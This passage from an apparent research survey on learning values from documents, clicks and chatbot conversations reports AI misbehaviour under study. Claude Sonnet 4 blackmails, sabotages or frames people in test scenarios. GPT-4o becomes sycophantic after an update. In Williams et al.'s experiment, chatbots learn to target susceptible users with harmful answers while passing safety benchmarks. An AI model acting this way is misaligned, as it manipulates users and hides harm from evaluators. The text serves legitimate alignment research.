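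The wording of a question can push people towards an answer. In one interview, GPT-4 asked whether it was ethical to steal a loaf of bread "if it is to feed a starving child", and the participant agreed because a child needed help. An equally true description of the theft might have mentioned the baker's children and led to a different answer. Armstrong's warning about leading questions applies even to a system that has no goal of steering people, if its likelihood function doesn't account for how the question was worded.

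### Teaching the reasons

Chatbot developers now write down values at length and use the documents in training. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), published in January, explains why the company wants its chatbot Claude to behave in certain ways and keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes matters. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a formal framework for model behaviour. The core of the Spec is the Chain of Command, which is used to decide which instructions apply in a given situation. OpenAI wants the preamble, which sets out general aims, to help resolve doubts about how to apply the rest.

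Anthropic in particular is counting on reasons to carry over to situations that no example covers. In the clearest test, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026, *Model Spec Midtraining*) trained two copies of a small language model on identical chats expressing preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Beforehand, they had trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to valuing affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to pro-American values. After training on the chats, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

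Like the route round the rug, the cheese chats fitted both explanations, and the documents settled which one each copy learned.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether including reasons in training examples helps with more serious behaviour. They put Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it behaved badly 22% of the time. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant turning down similar opportunities reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated new answers with an instruction to consider ethics and values, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant in these answers also turned down every opportunity but tended to explain why, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%.

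In another dataset, users described their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave them thoughtful advice, but the assistant had no such opportunities itself. Three million tokens of this data worked as well as 85 million tokens of the examples with reasons, and did better on a broader test of behaviour. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate of bad behaviour rose to 19%.

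These results don't fully separate the effect of explanations from that of examples, because the model learned from example answers that included the reasons, and the better answers may have differed in other ways too. Training on documents separates the two more clearly. Kutasov and colleagues reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

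Li and colleagues found that documents and examples worked best together. In similar tests, the combination reduced bad behaviour from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Examples with step-by-step reasoning but no documents reduced it only to 48% and 14%. As the number of these examples grew towards 80,000, the second model came to do equally well without the documents. Explanations may therefore help partly by reducing the number of examples a model needs.

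Li and colleagues added either explanations or an equal length of more specific subrules to the same five rules. Both additions reduced bad behaviour. Explanations were not clearly better overall, but they were better at stopping the models from twisting a rule to justify harm. One model twisted rules this way 20% of the time with the rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

All this evidence comes from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. The safety tests concern acts like blackmail, where hardly anyone disputes the right answer, so they don't show how well a written principle captures values on which people differ. In the cheese experiment, each model adopted the reason its documents gave, so a developer who explains good behaviour with the wrong reason could spread that mistake to subjects the examples never covered.

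## Everyday user behaviour: thumbs-up, clicks and time spent

Chatbot users give evidence about their values when they click a thumbs-up, rephrase a question, stay for an hour or leave, though few of them write out their principles or label pairs of answers. This behavioural evidence costs developers almost nothing to collect, and it comes from the people who use the product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that it had trained partly on such evidence.

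### The GPT-4o update

On Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap, and on Monday it started restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

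OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* came out within days and says that the update "focused too much on short-term feedback". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, is more detailed and more cautious about the cause. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data, changes to how the model used its memory of each user, and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

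OpenAI established that the new model was more sycophantic, that the update had added the thumbs reward, and that its tests had missed the problem. Its early assessment of the cause is that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data probably made things worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Retraining the model without the thumbs reward would have tested that reward's role directly, but neither account mentions such a test.

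To illustrate the presumed mechanism, suppose a frank answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main reward but 3 points lower on the thumbs reward. The frank answer has the higher total only if the thumbs reward has less than a third of the main reward's weight. If a developer adds the thumbs reward at half the main reward's weight, the model learns to flatter, even though the main reward hasn't changed.

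Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small share of users who received the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

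Those positive signals included thumbs-up and thumbs-down, so the same kind of click helped OpenAI train the model and then approve it. If users click thumbs-up too readily for flattery, an A/B test that counts those clicks will register more flattery as an improvement. OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy, to give long-term satisfaction more weight, and to block launches over problems that testers notice but can't measure.

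### Who reacts, and to what

Meta published a more controlled experiment on a similar signal. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart that people can attach to an answer from the company's chatbot. They trained a reward model to predict which answers would get a heart, then trained three versions of a chatbot with different weights on that prediction. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

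| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so answers containing "bye" were about twice as likely as others to get one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye to people who weren't leaving. Only about 0.1% of answers get a heart, so a 28% increase means 28 more hearts per 100,000 answers, while the same change added about 2,100 answers containing "bye".

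Users also leave hearts more often in some kinds of conversation, such as companionship, recommendations and personal writing. Someone who gets a correct tax calculation has less reason to leave one. The reward model learned from a million answers and treated every one without a heart as a negative example, whether the user disliked it, liked it and moved on, or never thought of reacting.

Differences in how often people react can make the less popular kind of answer look more popular. Suppose 90% of users prefer frank answers and leave a heart on 0.05% of them, while the other 10% prefer flattery and leave a heart on 1% of flattering answers. If the chatbot gives random users 100,000 answers of each kind, the frank ones get 45 hearts and the flattering ones get 100. An algorithm that ignores who reacts would rate flattery as more than twice as popular.

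People also can't react to something they never see. If a chatbot opens every answer with a compliment, its users' clicks can't show whether they would prefer answers without one. In Jeon and colleagues' terms, the choice set contains only what the system offered, which it selected partly based on earlier clicks.

### What people engage with and what they say they want

Social media companies have learned from behaviour for much longer than chatbot developers have. In 2023 Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replies, reposts and staying on a post for at least two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared this ranking with what users said they wanted.

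In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and they also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from. Because the newest tweets already reflect whom a person chose to follow, the comparison isolates what the algorithm adds.

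The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much answers about the newest tweets varied.

| Outcome | Ranked tweets compared with newest tweets |
|---|---|
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Author expresses anger, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of political opponents afterwards | −0.17 |
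| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's experiments found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranking algorithm. Yet the people in this study only slightly preferred its choices overall, and they liked the political tweets it chose less than the newest ones. By the logic of the scale test for pooled data, noise alone can't easily explain this, because the preference reversed for political tweets.

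Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the roughly 20 tweets that each person had rated, choosing the ten that the person most wanted to see. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than the ones Twitter had picked. They were also less hostile towards the reader's own side, but about as hostile towards the other side. Nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, so people would have seen less of what their opponents think.

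When several tweets had the same rating, the researchers put the less hostile ones first instead of picking at random, which greatly reduced hostile content without increasing people's exposure to their own side. They had to supply this rule themselves because it came from neither clicks nor ratings. They note that a pool of 20 tweets, about half of them picked for engagement, may have contained few civil tweets from political opponents. The study measured reactions to single tweets over two weeks, so it can't show lasting effects. Its participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

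### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* how a platform that wants to make people happy could still be misled by measuring engagement. They compare the platform to a party host whose guest has absent-mindedly eaten a whole bowl of crisps. If the host sees the empty bowl as a sign of enjoyment, they will refill it, although the guest may be hoping that someone takes it away.

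In their model, each user has two selves. The reflective self gets a value v from each item, such as a video, and gives up W, the value of doing something else. After each item, it still wants more with probability q. The impulsive self simply reacts to what is on the screen. With probability p, an item hooks it, and the user goes on to the next item whether or not the reflective self has had enough. The averages for a visit are

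items watched = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

value received = (v − W) / (1 − q) − W × p / (1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the items the reflective self wanted. The second covers the extra items, which take up time and have no value to the reflective self.

Suppose v = 2 and W = 1. The platform starts with videos that satisfy people after five items on average, and tries two ways of making them watch more.

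| Videos | q | p | Items watched | Value received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More of lasting interest | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |

Both changes raise the average visit from five items to eight, but one raises the value of a visit from 5 to 8 and the other cuts it to 2. A platform that looks only at average length can't tell them apart. If it treats the longer visits as a sign of success and keeps raising p, engagement will rise steadily until p passes 0.83, when the value of a visit falls below zero and users suddenly quit because the reflective self no longer chooses to visit.

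This is partial identifiability again, and the platform could resolve it through another channel, by asking people how many videos they had wanted to watch. Those who saw the videos of lasting interest would say eight on average, and those who saw the compulsive ones would say five. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that surveys produce far less data than clicks, so they suggest using surveys mainly to find out whether engagement is a good guide for a given kind of content.

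The model fits the common formalism fairly well, because a designer can write a likelihood in which some clicks come from impulse and others from reflection. But the designer must also decide whether the impulsive or the reflective self has the values that count. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly choose the reflective self. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a learner can't derive this kind of normative assumption from behaviour.

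### The case for watching what people do

There is a good case for trusting behaviour more than these results suggest. People can easily tell a survey that they want long articles about foreign policy and then never open one, so a service that relies on their answers will show them things they don't read. People also look up illnesses, debts and embarrassing hobbies that they would leave out of any list of interests. Milli and colleagues' third timeline showed fewer tweets from political opponents, but users might have read those tweets with interest despite saying they didn't want them.

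Han and colleagues also argue against the usual alternative, paid annotators, because they follow guidelines that a company wrote, so training on their judgements optimises what researchers think users want. Despite their faults, hearts did carry some information about satisfaction. New users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. However, cheerful people may be more likely both to leave hearts and to come back, and Kleinberg and colleagues show with a model that people can return to a service that gives them much less than it could.

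Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising value if no item is very compulsive and all items are about equally valuable. A recipe site may meet these conditions, while an endless feed of short videos probably doesn't. Even when users don't act on impulse, engagement can be a poor guide to value if some items are more valuable than others. For example, someone who needs a ten-minute explanation may sit through an hour-long series because the site offers nothing shorter.

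As with the cake eater who asks for toast, neither what people say nor what they do deserves automatic priority. If someone says they want to watch less but keeps watching, it would help to know whether they set a time limit when the service offers one, and whether they keep it. These choices are also behaviour, but the person makes them when the next video isn't already playing.

### Learning from real conversations

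Chatbot users' follow-up messages are richer evidence than clicks, because they often respond to the last answer. Researchers disagree about how many of these messages contain feedback. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a collection of conversations people shared in return for free access to a chatbot. The model labelled 17% as negative feedback, 1% as positive feedback and 82% as neutral. Most of the neutral messages were new, unrelated requests.

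Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 34 WildChat conversations themselves and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages. Much of the difference probably comes from definitions. Liu and colleagues count rephrased requests, and requests for information the answer left out, as negative feedback. Peng and colleagues treat a relevant follow-up question as a sign of interest, and therefore as mildly positive. A user who writes "And what about the costs?" could be complaining or keen to hear more, so how researchers classify the message can determine whether training discourages or rewards the answer.

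Peng and colleagues left out the neutral messages and trained a reward model on the remaining 186,000 reactions. They compared it with eight reward models that other developers had trained mainly on annotators' comparisons.

| Test | Trained on user reactions | Best of the eight others |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, a general test | 86.0% | 95.1% |
| PPE Human, which tests agreement with people's choices | 62.5% | 64.6% |
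| JudgeBench | 66.0% | 70.2% |
| PPE Correctness, which tests factual accuracy | 65.6% | 64.4% |
| RM-Bench Hard, in which polished style can mislead | 69.7% | 62.8% |

The model trained on reactions was worse on the general test but better at preferring correct answers to well-presented ones. Peng and colleagues suggest that users complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong, whereas an annotator may never try the answer out. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because the models had different starting points and a large language model had interpreted the users' messages. When Peng and colleagues drew the same amount of data from ten times as many users, the reward model improved, an advantage that a small team of annotators can't offer.

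Users also give chatbots negative feedback for correctly refusing dangerous requests. Peng and colleagues found 572 such cases, about 0.3% of the data, and corrected their labels. A smaller version of their reward model preferred the proper refusal 90.4% of the time with the correction and 28.5% of the time without it. Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average, partly because some users praise a chatbot for breaking its rules.

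Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. They had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had complained about, either with the complaint included or from the original request alone, and trained small models on the results. With WildChat data, including the complaints raised one model's score on 80 short questions from 6.38 to 6.86 out of 10. On a set of longer and harder requests, it lowered the score from 28.0 to 23.4, below the model's score of 26.0 before this training. One explanation they offer is that the harder requests already stated what the user wanted, so a model that had learned to infer unstated wishes followed them less closely.

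Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the scoring instead. They had two models revise 1,000 real answers with and without the user's complaint. Seeing the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. They then asked a strong language model to pick the better revision in cases where only the one based on the complaint had fixed the problem. It chose correctly in only 34% of the larger model's cases and 54% of the smaller model's. Liu and colleagues' benchmarks also used a language model as judge, so their scores may understate how much the complaints helped.

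The figures for real conversations need some caution because an answer counted as fixed if it addressed the complaint, which favours revisions written after seeing the complaint. The automatic verdicts also agreed only weakly with a human check. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues found the same pattern in 2,000 answers with deliberately inserted errors, for which the automatic verdicts were much more reliable. Feedback raised the larger model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the smaller one's from 43% to 78%. Users evidently notice things that a language model doesn't detect, including when it is used as the judge.

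Only 47.9% of the real complaints applied to everyone who might ask the same question. The rest were personal, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions that it should be vegan. Training one chatbot on such complaints teaches it to apply one user's preferences to everybody. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) instead learns from each user's conversation history, and reports clear improvements when it measures success user by user.

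Some newer methods learn from users' follow-up messages without sorting them into praise and complaint. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), the follow-up message itself determines how strongly training changes the earlier answer. If a user asks for an email and then asks what 27 × 4 is, the training signal is close to zero. There is no need to interpret unrelated messages, but the model can still learn the wrong thing from a misleading one.

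Politeness can make users' messages misleading. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) had small language models work for simulated users by day and train each night on the attempts those users seemed to approve of. A separate model judged approval from the users' reactions. One version of this judge mistook polite resignation, such as thanking the assistant for trying, for approval, and three of five runs on a shopping task collapsed after the first night's training. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of five runs with this version stayed close to the results of training on true outcomes. After that the models slowly got worse, apparently because clear verdicts were too scarce.

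Interpreting users' reactions more accurately didn't help on a customer-service task where users couldn't see whether the assistant had done what they asked. The model interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the assistant. As with the judges in Lang and colleagues' installation example, the feedback never contained the information the model needed. Across 97 two-week runs on the shopping task, models trained on a larger share of failures tended to end up worse (a rank correlation of −0.81).

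### Learning whom to please

A model trained on feedback from individual users can also learn which users reward harmful answers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down from simulated users, some of whom rewarded answers that were bad for them. The chatbots learned to recognise these users from cues in the conversation and gave them harmful answers, while behaving appropriately with everyone else. This happened even when only 2% of users were susceptible.

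Such a change would barely show in an average over all users. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, any difference in scores disappeared. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved the models' test scores more than their behaviour. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but in some cases the chatbot learned a subtler way of getting approval.

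The researchers designed these simulated users to be exploitable, so the experiment can't show how often real feedback would have this effect. It does show a learner steering its own evidence, which is the danger in riggable learning, although nobody programmed it to do so. Williams and colleagues argue that paid annotators, despite their shared biases, are harder to exploit individually because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. This argument applies less to a chatbot that remembers its users, since it has a good deal of information about them.
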